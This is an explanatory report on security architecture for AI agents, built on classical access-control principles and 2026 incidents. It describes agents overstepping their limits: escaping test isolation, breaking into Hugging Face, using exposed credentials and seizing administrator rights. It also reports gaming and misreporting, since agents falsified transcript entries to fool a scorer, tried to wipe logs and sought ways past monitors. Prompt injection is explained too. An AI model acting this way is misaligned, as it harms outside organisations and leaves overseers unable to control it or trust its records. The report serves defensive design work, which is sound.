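# Architectural requirements for deploying AI agents: separated access rights, independent integrity monitoring and isolated audit

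## Agents, their authority and the older security principles

An AI agent is a language model running in a loop, where it chooses an action, carries it out through tools and uses the result to choose the next one. A person normally reads a chatbot's text before anything happens, but an agent edits files, runs commands, queries databases and sends messages, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone has read its output. The supply of tools for agents is growing fast. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside software.

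Security engineers have proposed three architectural requirements for AI agents: divided and narrowed access rights, a monitor outside the agent's reach that checks that the controls are intact, and a record of the agent's actions that the agent cannot change. They are architectural in that they apply to the software and accounts around the model, not to the model's training. Most of the thinking behind them comes from the era of shared mainframes, when the untrusted party was another user or another user's program.

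### The parts of a deployed agent

A language model can act only through the software around it. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the model itself as a function from a sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to a probability distribution over the next token, with no side effects and no lasting state.

The harness is the software that executes the model's tool calls and keeps its session state. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are command-line coding agents that each consist of a harness and a model. Tools are the operations that the harness offers to the model, such as reading a file or running a shell command. A tool call is a structured request by the model for a system outside it to read, write, compute or send something. Many tools need credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that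 a remote service accepts as proof of who is calling. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach.

An agent system may keep two kinds of record, a transcript and a log. The transcript is the running text of the session, including the instructions, the model's output and the tool results, and the harness feeds it back to the model at each turn. The log is for people who later want to know what the agent did. In a simple product the log may be just a saved transcript, in which case the evidence about the agent is also the agent's working memory.

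### One tool call from request to effect

An online shop, for example, might run a maintenance agent. When an automatic test of the checkout page starts to fail, an engineer asks the agent to fix the fault, open a change request (a proposed code edit that a colleague has to approve) and deploy the new version to the live site after approval. During this job, the agent saves its repaired code to the shop's code repository with a single call. That call passes through seven steps, and the authority behind it changes along the way.

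1. The engineer types her request. The authority is hers: the shop allows her to change the checkout code, and she hands on part of that right.
2. The harness assembles the text for the model from the shop's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the engineer's request and the transcript so far. The shop decided which tools appear there, so this step rests on the shop's authority.
3. The model produces a tool call that names the tool, the destination and the new code. The call is a proposal in text form and carries no authority of its own.
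4. The harness reads the call and either runs it or stops it. It may ask the engineer, or it may consult a policy gate, a component outside the model that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action. If nothing intervenes, the call runs with the rights of the account that started the harness. On a laptop that is usually the engineer's own account, with everything it can reach.
5. The tool contacts the repository and presents a credential. The repository authenticates the caller (establishes which account this is) and then authorises the action (decides whether this account may do it). What counts now is the authority attached to the credential, which may be much wider than anything the engineer meant to hand over.
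6. The repository stores the code and returns a result, which the harness adds to the transcript. This text should carry no authority, because other people may have written parts of it. The model nevertheless reads it in the same stream as the engineer's request.
7. The harness writes a log entry, and in a simple installation it does so under the same account that ran the command.

Surapani and colleagues treat the tool call as the basic unit of analysis because identity, intent, permission and policy must be considered together when it is made. They describe a call by its chain of principals, the operation, the target, the arguments, the scope of the delegation, the time and session, and the evidence of where the content behind the call came from. A repository that checks only a credential has the operation, the target and the last principal in the chain, so it cannot determine whether the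 engineer wanted the change or a stranger's comment prompted it.

A principal is a person, organisation or program whose authority one can state, limit and record. Surapani and colleagues arrange the principals of an agent system in five layers, numbered from zero:

| Layer | Principal | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | User | The engineer who asks for the repair |
| 1 | Operator | The shop, which configures the agent and issues its credentials |
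| 2 | Orchestrator | The maintenance agent, which plans the work |
| 3 | Sub-agent | A helper that the agent starts, for instance to run the tests |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The repository, the test runner, the deployment service |

Authority should flow down this list and obey attenuation, the rule that authority passed to another agent may shrink but never grow. Information follows different paths, so a second graph traces where each piece of content came from and where it can go. Tool endpoints appear in both graphs. The repository, for example, is something the agent needs permission to use and also a source of text it reads. The scheme comes from a narrative review of 89 sources, and its notation is intended as a shared vocabulary, not as formal semantics. In practice, the scheme helps show why checking that an agent has a valid credential is not enough.

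### Three ways an agent goes wrong

The simplest kind of failure is a mistake. The model misreads the fault and rewrites the tax calculation, or it deletes test data that somebody still needed. *Designing Agentic AI Systems with the ORCHIDEAS Framework* (Huang, 2026), a design guide published by the industry body Cloud Security Alliance, also counts it as an error when a model given a vague task invents a plausible sub-goal that nobody authorised.

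Prompt injection means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or a comment on a bug report. The attacker doesn't need an account at the shop, only a way to get text into the transcript, because the model cannot reliably distinguish its user's request from the contents of a document.

An agent may also overstep its authority to reach a legitimate goal, even when no outsider is involved and it has understood its task correctly. Huang calls this "autonomy shopping" and gives the example of an agent that is not allowed to send external email but does so through a different tool. At the shop, the agent might find another way to put the fix on the live site while its change request waits hours for a reviewer.

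Model developers have to treat these failures separately, since training that reduces one may do little for another. But they look the same at the repository, which in each case receives a call that the account is entitled to make and that nobody responsible wanted. Access controls can therefore work without anyone diagnosing what happened inside the model, which is a large part of their appeal.

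### What the mainframe era worked out

Operating systems acquired their protections over about five decades, usually in response to a particular kind of attack. Agents acquired many of an operating system's functions in about three years. Li and colleagues point out that agent designers treated the model as a cooperative component, whereas an operating system has to allow for hostile programs.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the United States Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Existing defences kept outsiders out. Anderson's concern was the malicious user who already had legitimate access, could run programs of his own, and might simply modify the operating system to suspend its controls. His answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference by any program to data, devices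 or other programs against a list of what that user may do. He set three criteria for it and gave a reason for each:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that users can alter is worth nothing.
- The system must always invoke it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the same standard.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that are demonstrably complete, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

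Anderson assessed Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the time, against these criteria. Most of it ran with the memory checks suspended, and with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. He also doubted the value of hiring teams to break into systems, arguing that if a team fails, the system's security is still unknown.

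The criteria apply to agents almost unchanged. Li and colleagues apply them to safety rules written into an agent's prompt and conclude that such rules meet none of the three. The model may fail to follow a rule, later text may override it, and nobody can test a large model on every possible input. A policy gate written in ordinary code may meet all three, provided that the agent cannot edit it and no tool bypasses it.

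Saltzer and Schroeder set out design principles that security engineers still cite in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, published three years after Anderson's work. Least privilege means that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident and shortens the list of programs to examine when someone has misused a privilege. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. An agent that receives a broad credential at the start of a session and uses it all day is relying on a remembered check of this kind.

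Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to the programs Saltzer and Schroeder had in mind. A payroll program does much the same thing every month, so an administrator can list the rights it needs. An agent decides what to do as it works, and the engineer who asks for a checkout repair does not know in advance which files it will involve. Any fixed set of rights will be either somewhat too narrow, leaving the agent stuck, or somewhat too wide.

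Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended mechanisms that need two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit boxes. When separate people or programs hold the keys, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise what the lock protects. Agents can fail in all three ways, since an error is an accident, prompt injection is a deception, and overstepping is a breach of trust. Businesses use a related idea called separation of duties, under which no one person may carry out every part of a sensitive transaction. For example, the clerk who enters an invoice does not also pay it. The computer scientists Clark and Wilson built this idea into a formal model of data integrity. According to the lecture notes *The Clark-Wilson Model*, the system gives each user a set of programs they may run. The model also calls for a log of every program run and who ran it, kept "in a way that cannot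 be subverted".

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) introduced the last of the classical ideas through an incident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Users of a compiler there could choose where it wrote its debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write in its own home directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. A user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

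Every component had followed its rules. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user and the licence, with no way to specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have helped for long, because the list of sensitive files kept changing. He preferred capabilities, unforgeable tokens that identify an object and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a token for the output file, the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics file, and nobody could gain access to the billing file merely by naming it.

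Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a variant of this problem, in which an agent acts on untrusted content from a tool endpoint with the user's authority. The agent is arguably worse off than the compiler, which at least had separate code for each of its two jobs. Capabilities help only partly. An agent whose token covers only the checkout code cannot touch the customer database, whatever instructions someone plants in a comment. It can still write bad checkout code, because the token permits that.

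### The three requirements and where they come from

Under separated access rights, no single agent holds all the rights needed to complete and conceal a consequential action. This combines least privilege, which limits each agent's rights, with separation of duties, which divides authority over an action among several parties. Hardy's compiler shows why limiting rights is not enough, since an agent can misuse a right it properly holds. A second party therefore has to check a proposed action before it takes effect.

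Integrity monitoring means that something outside the agent's trust domain checks that policies, configurations, sandboxes and monitors still match what the people responsible approved. A trust domain is the set of components that one party can change. The requirement adapts Anderson's demand for a tamper-proof mechanism that the system always invokes. Anderson expected experts to certify a small, stable piece of software before anyone used it, but the controls on an agent are often settings files and cloud permissions that staff edit routinely, so past certification is weak evidence of their current state. Behaviour monitoring, by contrast, watches the agent's actions for signs of error or misuse, and is itself one of the controls that integrity monitoring must check.

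An isolated audit system writes and keeps the record of an agent's actions, using components that the agent cannot alter, stop or delete. It is Clark and Wilson's log with the agent as the party who might subvert it. Saltzer and Schroeder had earlier doubted the proposal that a reliable record of a break-in might replace more elaborate prevention, because a clever attacker who gets into a computer can also undo the record stored inside it. Their objection applies to records within the intruder's reach, so the natural reply is to move the record elsewhere.

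None of these principles is new, as Surapani and colleagues admit of their own list. But they say two problems are still open. These are enforcement at the moment of the call and what they call aggregation bounds, which limit what an agent can bring about through many calls that are each permissible by themselves.

### The shop's agent under a careless set-up

Suppose the shop gave little thought to the agent's rights. The engineer starts the agent on her laptop, and it inherits her open sessions in most of the company's systems. In deployment, it uses a service account shared by all the shop's agents, to which someone once gave administrator rights to get past an error message. Huang lists both habits, forwarding a user's credentials and sharing an all-powerful account, as recurring mistakes in agent design. The agent's rights compare with the needs of its task as follows.

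| System | What the repair needs | What the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Issue tracker | Read one report | Read and edit all reports |
| Code repository | Read the checkout code, write to one new branch | Write to every branch, change the review rules |
| Test runner | Start the checkout tests, read the results | Edit or switch off any test |
| Change requests | Open one request | Open, approve and merge requests |
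| Deployment service | Release one approved version | Release any version at any time |
| Secrets store | No direct access | Read every key, including the payment provider's |
| Customer database | No access | Read and change orders and addresses |
| Harness settings | No access | Edit its own permission rules |
| Log store | Have its actions recorded | Write and delete entries |

The shop's rules forbid the agent to deploy code that no colleague has approved. Saltzer and Schroeder explain why such a rule does little to establish what the agent can do. To find out whether a user can access a file, they write, one has to ask whether he has access now, then whether he can change the list of those who have access, and then whether he can change who may change that list. The shop's restriction fails at each stage, because the agent can release the code directly, approve its own request, or remove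 the rule that requires approval. It can then delete the entries that would show what happened. If the shop took away only the agent's right to approve, the agent could still rewrite the review rules so that it didn't need a colleague's approval.

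## The 2026 agent incidents and the boundary that failed in each

In 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into the systems of organisations that had no part in their tasks. These cases involved two kinds of failure. In a containment failure, an agent reaches something it should not be able to reach, such as the open internet from a sealed test. In an authorisation failure, an agent misuses something its operators gave it, such as a valid credential. One incident can involve both, but they need different controls.

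The best-documented cases come from tests and training runs, often with the usual safeguards reduced so that the developer could see what a model was capable of. This makes them poor evidence of how often commercial agents misbehave, but they are more useful for judging the software around the model, because a sandbox should contain a model even when its other safeguards are off.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

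In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, two staff members of the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which drew on six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 agent transcripts. They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free in the analysis and could redact non-public information.

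The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task names a known vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to build a working attack that uses it and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data hidden in the target, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran the test without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work and relied on isolation instead. Each agent worked in its own container, an isolated software environment with no direct internet connection. It got software packages from Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran internally and many agents shared.

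Many of the tasks appear to have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents later discussed with each other. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and about 5% of those in the attack used GPT-5.6 Sol, a released model. Some agents had budgets that let them run for days. An agent with an unsolvable task and a large budget kept looking for other ways to obtain its flag.

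On 8 July, agents found that they could leave messages for each other in Artifactory. By 13 July, about 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags directly, and according to Wijk and colleagues they could have submitted them for a perfect score. But the agents wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Much of what followed, including the attack on Hugging Face, was an attempt to learn about or deceive this scorer, which OpenAI was not running.

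The agents had meanwhile reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed in a public dataset and posted them for the others. The next day agents found weaknesses in the way Hugging Face processes uploaded data, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, its agents ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from the first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

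Many agents noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues searched the transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which alerted one. The instructions stated the limits of the task clearly enough, but nothing outside the model enforced them.

### The warnings before the break-in

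OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents in training runs had been leaving notes in Artifactory since May, and by 26 May an internal team had seen the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 26 June, agents in an earlier ExploitGym run made themselves administrators of Artifactory and created a permanent account. They then installed add-ons that let them run commands on Artifactory.

A monitoring tool raised an alert about network scanning on 27 June. The staff on call traced it to ExploitGym and identified the improvised message board, but advised that the test did not need to be stopped. Responders did not find the unauthorised account and the add-ons until 5 July, after the agents' heavy traffic had made Artifactory unavailable. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw it knew about and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents had a new message board the next day.

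This was partly a failure of behaviour monitoring. The tool produced an alert and people investigated, but the test continued. The unauthorised account existed for nine days in Artifactory, a service the agents' isolation depended on. Routinely comparing Artifactory's accounts and add-ons with an approved list could have exposed the account without anyone having to interpret the agents' behaviour.

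Hugging Face discovered the July attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an intrusion by an autonomous agent. It did not know then who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that enough evidence survived the intrusion for Hugging Face to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded events.

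OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, while agents were attacking its internal infrastructure. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in, which linked the two investigations. OpenAI has since introduced monitoring that examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. By the company's own retrospective estimate, this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. As the June alert showed, someone must also act on the warning.

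### Tests with an open door

The agents at OpenAI had to get past their isolation, while in the cases that Anthropic and Google reported, the isolation was missing. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) compares the three companies' incidents using their public statements, technical reports where they exist, and press coverage.

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, after a review of 141,006 test sessions. The agents' task was to attack simulated targets, and their instructions described an offline exercise, but an outside party had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Claude models, running without their standard cyber safeguards, accessed and in some cases compromised real systems. One fictional target had the same name as a real organisation, and the model treated signs that it had reached real infrastructure as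 part of the exercise. In another case, an agent in a simulated supply-chain attack published a malicious package in the Python Package Index, a public library from which programmers worldwide install code.

The first review covered 141,006 sessions but was incomplete. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January, that involved an early prototype of Claude Opus 4.6. Staff found it only when they examined sessions that the review had left out. Raftari concludes that a clean audit result is weak evidence unless the organisation can show that its transcripts are complete and that its search would have found a problem.

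Google's case is less well documented, because the company has published no technical report. In May, its Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real organisations during tests run by the security company Irregular. The test environment should have been closed but had an internet connection. Gemini guessed a password in one case and used credentials from public repositories in the other two. Google's vice-president of security engineering confirmed the accesses when the press reported them in September, and said the model had believed the websites were within the scope of its test. The company also said the model had stopped each time. One of Anthropic's research models likewise stopped after recognising that its target was real. Stopping limits the damage, but Gemini stopped only after it had gained unauthorised access.

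Raftari mainly distinguishes isolation that agents defeat from isolation that people set up wrongly. To protect against the first, a developer has to test its sandbox against agents at least as capable as those it will hold, including attempts to get out through shared services. Protecting against the second is much simpler, because the developer only has to check before and during a test that the environment has no route to the internet. The tests at Anthropic and Google were described as having no internet access, but the network did not enforce this. Integrity monitoring is meant to find this kind of gap.

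OpenAI's agents have also escaped from sandboxes during training. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026), which proposes stronger isolation of agents, cites an OpenAI report that describes several such cases.

### Misusing access that was already there

Tighter container isolation would not have prevented everything the agents did. In May, agents began leaving notes in Artifactory, the package store, without exploiting any flaw. They were allowed to connect to it, and OpenAI had given them shared credentials to fetch software packages. Those credentials also let them write files that other agents could read. Isolating each container more tightly would not have stopped the notes as long as the agents could still use Artifactory, which they needed for their work.

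Another case from May involved a training task that depended on a missing protein database file. OpenAI had deliberately given the agents in this experiment internet access. After searching in vain, one agent found a Hugging Face user's publicly exposed access token and used it to look for the file. The agent stayed within its permitted network access but had no right to use the token, and the network controls could check only whether the connection was allowed.

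OpenAI also describes a seemingly trivial task in which an agent had to publish a post on a practice social media site with a particular time stamp. The agent's interface had no function for setting the time. The agent explored its environment, found that its browser ran with full administrator rights, and used them to take control of the machine and change the time. Training rewarded the agent for completing the task. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model in the July attack. The browser needed none of those rights, so applying least privilege would have been a more direct fix than adding another layer of isolation.

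Ordinary businesses are more likely to meet this second kind of failure, because a useful agent has to reach live systems. Suppose the online shop adds a customer-service agent with permission to cancel orders. A customer asks it to cancel her delivery, and it cancels the order of someone with a similar name. The agent runs in a perfect sandbox that lets it connect only to the order system. Its credential is valid and its account is allowed to cancel orders, so the order system can't distinguish the mistaken cancellation from a legitimate one.

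The shop could prevent it with a credential that works only for orders belonging to the customer in the conversation, or with a policy gate that compares the order's owner with the person who made the request. Both take into account whom the agent was acting for, which was missing from the call. The same reasoning applies if the maintenance agent deletes the live customer database while cleaning up test data. A sandbox protects systems the agent isn't meant to reach, but the shop connected the agent to this database.

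Raftari gives the example of hacking tests, where an attack may be legitimate against a simulated server and unlawful against a real one. Being able to connect to a server does not mean having permission to attack it, and a written statement of scope restricts a program only after someone translates it into permissions. Abdollahi and colleagues also acknowledge the limits of isolation, listing misuse of authorised remote services among the things their design does not guarantee against.

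The Hugging Face attack combined both kinds of failure. The agents first had to get out of OpenAI's network, and then used software flaws and other people's valid credentials to advance through Hugging Face. If the isolation had held, those credentials would have been useless to them. But the isolation depended on a shared service whose permissions were too broad, so containment is hard to treat as a separate problem that a developer can solve first.

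### Whether agents altered their records

The agents in the July incident got false entries into their transcripts on a small scale. No one has confirmed that they rewrote or deleted earlier entries in the main record, and the evidence that any agent switched off its monitoring is even weaker.

The agents had reason to tamper with their transcripts because they expected a scorer to read them, and many had already come across their flag in a way they thought would disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents in their dataset showed a clear interest in tampering. Earlier estimates, based on looser criteria, were around 50%. Over several days, the agents developed ways to make a transcript show one command while the system ran another, or show output that the recorded command had never produced.

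At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain such false entries. Those that the investigators found were obvious tests. In one, the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" where a command should have returned "REAL", and the preparations for the deception are still visible. Wijk and colleagues looked for subtler falsification and for agents using falsification to achieve something larger. They found neither, though they point out that skilful tampering would be hard to detect.

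Agents were less successful at altering the record of what they had already done. They often edited or deleted log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism recorded those. Some agents recognised this, and one described the logs it could reach as "Not source of truth." Others tried to trigger a reset of their container, which would have wiped recent entries from the transcript. The investigators saw no sign that this worked during the period they examined, which ended on 13 July.

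The agents had the same motive to edit both records. They could edit the logs they had access to, but apparently not the transcripts stored elsewhere. Those transcripts still contained false entries, because the agents had gained control of a component that carried out tool calls and returned their results. Isolating an audit record therefore does not help much if the agents can falsify what goes into it.

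OpenAI reports that models tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs, but that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding of false output in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. The two statements may concern different records, or OpenAI may be counting only changes to existing entries. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so they do not address the discrepancy. Their evidence is more specific, with a count and worked examples, so it is safer to assume that false entries reached at least one record that people relied on.

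That evidence has weaknesses of its own:

- The transcripts and messages are incomplete. The investigators estimate that they had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board for the period.
- They depended heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, which were far too long for three people. It made a number of errors, and the same model had taken part in the attack. They could not rule out that it misled them.
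- They had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure and could not question the research model.
- Agents gained deeper access to OpenAI's systems after 13 July. By 19 July they had administrator rights over the machines that ran Artifactory, and OpenAI copied the message board the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had materially altered the copy, but cannot exclude it.

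Abdollahi and colleagues go further in their abstract, saying that follow-up audits found agents "disabling monitoring and tampering with logs". The abstract does not name the audits. The claim about logs fits what Wijk and colleagues found, if tampering includes false entries and edits to local files. The claim about monitoring has no clear counterpart in the main findings of either report on the July incident. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks, including by faking the health checks that OpenAI's infrastructure ran on them, but this does not show that an agent turned a monitor off.

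*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) also mentions internal models evading monitoring. It reports that a METR staff member spent three weeks testing part of Anthropic's agent monitoring in March 2026 and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. These might have given agents opportunities to interfere with monitors, but a human tester finding a vulnerability is not evidence that an agent exploited it. The claim about disabled monitoring remains unconfirmed.

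### The incidents by failed boundary

The table separates the stages of the OpenAI case, since different boundaries failed at different times.

| Incident | Kind of failure | Boundary that failed | Requirement it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents leave notes in the package store, May | Authorisation | Shared credentials for fetching packages also allowed agents to exchange messages | Separated access rights |
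| OpenAI agent uses a stranger's exposed token, May | Authorisation | Nothing checked whether the agent was entitled to use the token | Separated access rights |
| OpenAI agents take over the package store, June | Containment | Unauthorised account remained undiscovered for nine days | Integrity monitoring |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, July | Both | Flaws in the package store opened a route to the internet; exposed credentials and further flaws opened Hugging Face | Separated access rights and integrity monitoring |
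| False entries in OpenAI transcripts, July | Containment | Agents gained control of a component that handled their tool calls | Isolated audit |
| Anthropic's three incidents, disclosed in July | Containment | Test environment described as offline had live internet access | Integrity monitoring |
| Anthropic's fourth incident, disclosed in September | Missed in the first review | Review left out some sessions | Isolated audit, in particular complete records |
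| Gemini reaches three organisations, May | Both | Unintended internet access, followed by a guessed password or exposed credentials | Integrity monitoring and separated access rights |

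## The argument for controls an agent cannot reach

Each of the 2026 incidents suggested a specific repair, such as closing a network route or narrowing a shared credential. The case for the three architectural requirements is more general, since it has to cover failures that nobody has seen yet. It rests on four premises:

1. An agent with real privileges will sometimes attempt something that nobody authorised.
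2. Training and prompts cannot at present rule this out.
3. A control that the agent can change, or that works only if the agent complies, is likely to fail in just those cases.
4. The possible harm, together with the loss of a reliable record, justifies the cost of controls without this weakness.

If these premises hold, then access decisions, integrity checks and records belong in trust domains other than the agent's own. The argument applies equally to an agent with hostile intentions and to one that has misread its task or followed a planted instruction.

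### How often agents attempt something unauthorised

The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show that such attempts happen. Case studies by researchers at Anthropic also describe agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. In some cases the agent followed a harmful request, and in others it acted against the user's instructions.

The rate at which agents compromise real systems is unknown. Anthropic's first review of its hacking tests found that agents had done so in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. But *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026), which analyses the OpenAI and Anthropic disclosures, cautions that these disclosures do not establish an incident frequency or an escape probability. Many of the runs may have given the agent no opportunity to go wrong, and the review missed at least one incident.

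The argument holds even if agents rarely attempt unauthorised actions. Suppose the online shop's agents carry out 200 tasks a day and attempt something unauthorised once in 10,000 tasks. Over a year, they would carry out 73,000 tasks and make about seven such attempts. If the shop had first tested the agents on 500 tasks, it would have had a 95% chance of seeing no unauthorised attempts.

### What training and prompts leave open

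The Frontier Model Forum, a joint body of the large AI developers, traces prompt injection to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and outside data. A safety rule in the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions to the model, is part of the same text as the material it should guard against. In *Parallax*, Fokou (2026) makes this the central objection to such rules, saying that they operate at the same level of abstraction as the threats.

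Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* gives an example from a guide by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Eric Johnson of the security training organisation SANS Institute, and three AWS specialists. A company instructs its agent to show each user only the records that the user may see, but someone persuades the agent to show more. Rittenhouse and Johnson would instead limit the database query to the user's own permissions, so that the model never receives forbidden records and cannot disclose them.

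Training changes how agents behave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Anthropic reported that an older model continued its attack after receiving evidence that the target was real, while its latest model stopped once it recognised this. One could reasonably hope that further progress will make external controls unnecessary.

It is hard to know when that point has arrived. Suppose the shop would accept one unauthorised attempt in a hundred years, or one in 7.3 million tasks. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if *n* tests in a row produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. The shop would therefore need about 22 million tests in a row without an unauthorised attempt.

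Those tests would also have to resemble real use, and the agent would have to behave the same way in both. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC and partners, 2026), published by a group of government cyber security agencies, warns that agents may change their behaviour during evaluations, and that existing evaluations can be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions.

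The premise is a claim about the present, and better training could eventually make it false. An organisation that wanted to rely on such an improvement would still need a trustworthy record of what its agents had done, which is one of the requirements the argument supports.

### Controls that fail together with the agent

A control should be measured by how often it fails when the agent attempts something unauthorised. The overall compliance rate is the wrong measure because it includes tasks in which the control was not needed. The shop's agent may follow a rule in its prompt in 99.99% of tasks, but the remaining 0.01% are the seven cases a year in which the rule was needed.

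By comparison, a policy gate that runs on a separate system and misses 5% of unauthorised actions would let through about 0.37 of the seven attempts a year, or one every two to three years. Its errors have causes of their own, so they don't automatically coincide with the agent's.

This reasoning is stronger for some failures than for others. An agent that has misread its task may still obey a rule to ask before deleting anything, and it has no reason to edit its own permission settings. Prompt rules can catch many such mistakes. They are least dependable against a planted instruction to ignore them, or against an agent that treats a restriction as an obstacle to its task. The shop cannot know beforehand which kind of failure will occur.

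Li and colleagues grade defences on Anderson's three criteria for a reference monitor and reach a similar conclusion. Their grades are below, with the technical names put into plainer words.

| Defence | Always invoked | Tamper-proof | Verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the system prompt | No | No | No |
| Markers around untrusted text | No | No | No |
| Training the model to rank instructions by their source | Partly | No | No |
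| Training the model to separate instructions from data | Partly | No | No |
| Interception of tool calls | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Control of information flows, or a separate model for untrusted text | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Limits on which tools the agent may use | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Proactive monitoring | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Rules in a dedicated constraint language | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Formal policy enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
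| Sandbox on the host computer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first four defences work through the text that the model reads or through its training, and none of them is tamper-proof, because injected text can override them. The others run outside the model. Li and colleagues count a defence as verifiable only if someone can check its policy in advance, so a monitor that relies on another model's judgement gets partial credit. The grades are based on reasoning about types of mechanism, not on measured success rates. Sandboxes get full marks as a type, but a particular sandbox does not deserve them if someone has left a network route open by mistake.

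### Why being outside the model is not enough

Li and colleagues call placing checks outside the model "necessary but not sufficient", because a check also has to cover every path to what it protects. In the coding agents they tested, checks often sat in individual tools, so a rule enforced by one tool did not apply to another that could reach the same file.

A monitor that is a language model has another weakness, because it reads text the agent wrote. That text may sway its judgment in the agent's favor, even if the monitor runs on a separate machine under a separate account.

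A control can also be outside the model but still inside the agent's trust domain. The harness is separate from the model, but on the engineer's laptop both act through her account. If the agent's tools can edit the harness's settings, the agent can change the rules for its own tool calls. The "yes" for tamper-proofness given to tool-call interception is therefore correct only where the agent cannot change those settings. Li and colleagues make the same point about records, since an agent's transcript is usually stored in files that its tools can modify.

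Finally, the gate's rules may be wrong. *Agentic AI Containment Architecture for Security Hardening* (ElBendary, 2026) distinguishes structural integrity, which ordinary code can verify, from semantic safety, which it cannot fully verify. The shop's gate can confirm that a colleague approved this exact version of the checkout code, but not that the code calculates tax correctly. ElBendary adds that errors in outdated or badly modelled rules spread to everything that relies on those rules.

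### Mitchell's five requirements

R. J. Mitchell gives the fullest version of the argument in a paper published in April 2026. *When the Agent Is the Adversary* (2026), a guide for users of the coding agent Codex CLI that shares the paper's main title, summarises it. Mitchell's starting point is that designers should treat the agent as an adversary, not as a cooperative component that needs protection from its own mistakes. He examines four kinds of containment and finds a way for each to fail:

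- **Alignment training** fails if the agent modifies itself in ways that bypass it.
- **Sandboxes** fail if the agent discovers a path through the isolation.
- **Interception of tool calls** fails if a harmful call looks harmless.
- **Audit systems within the agent's reach** fail if the agent learns what triggers them and avoids it.

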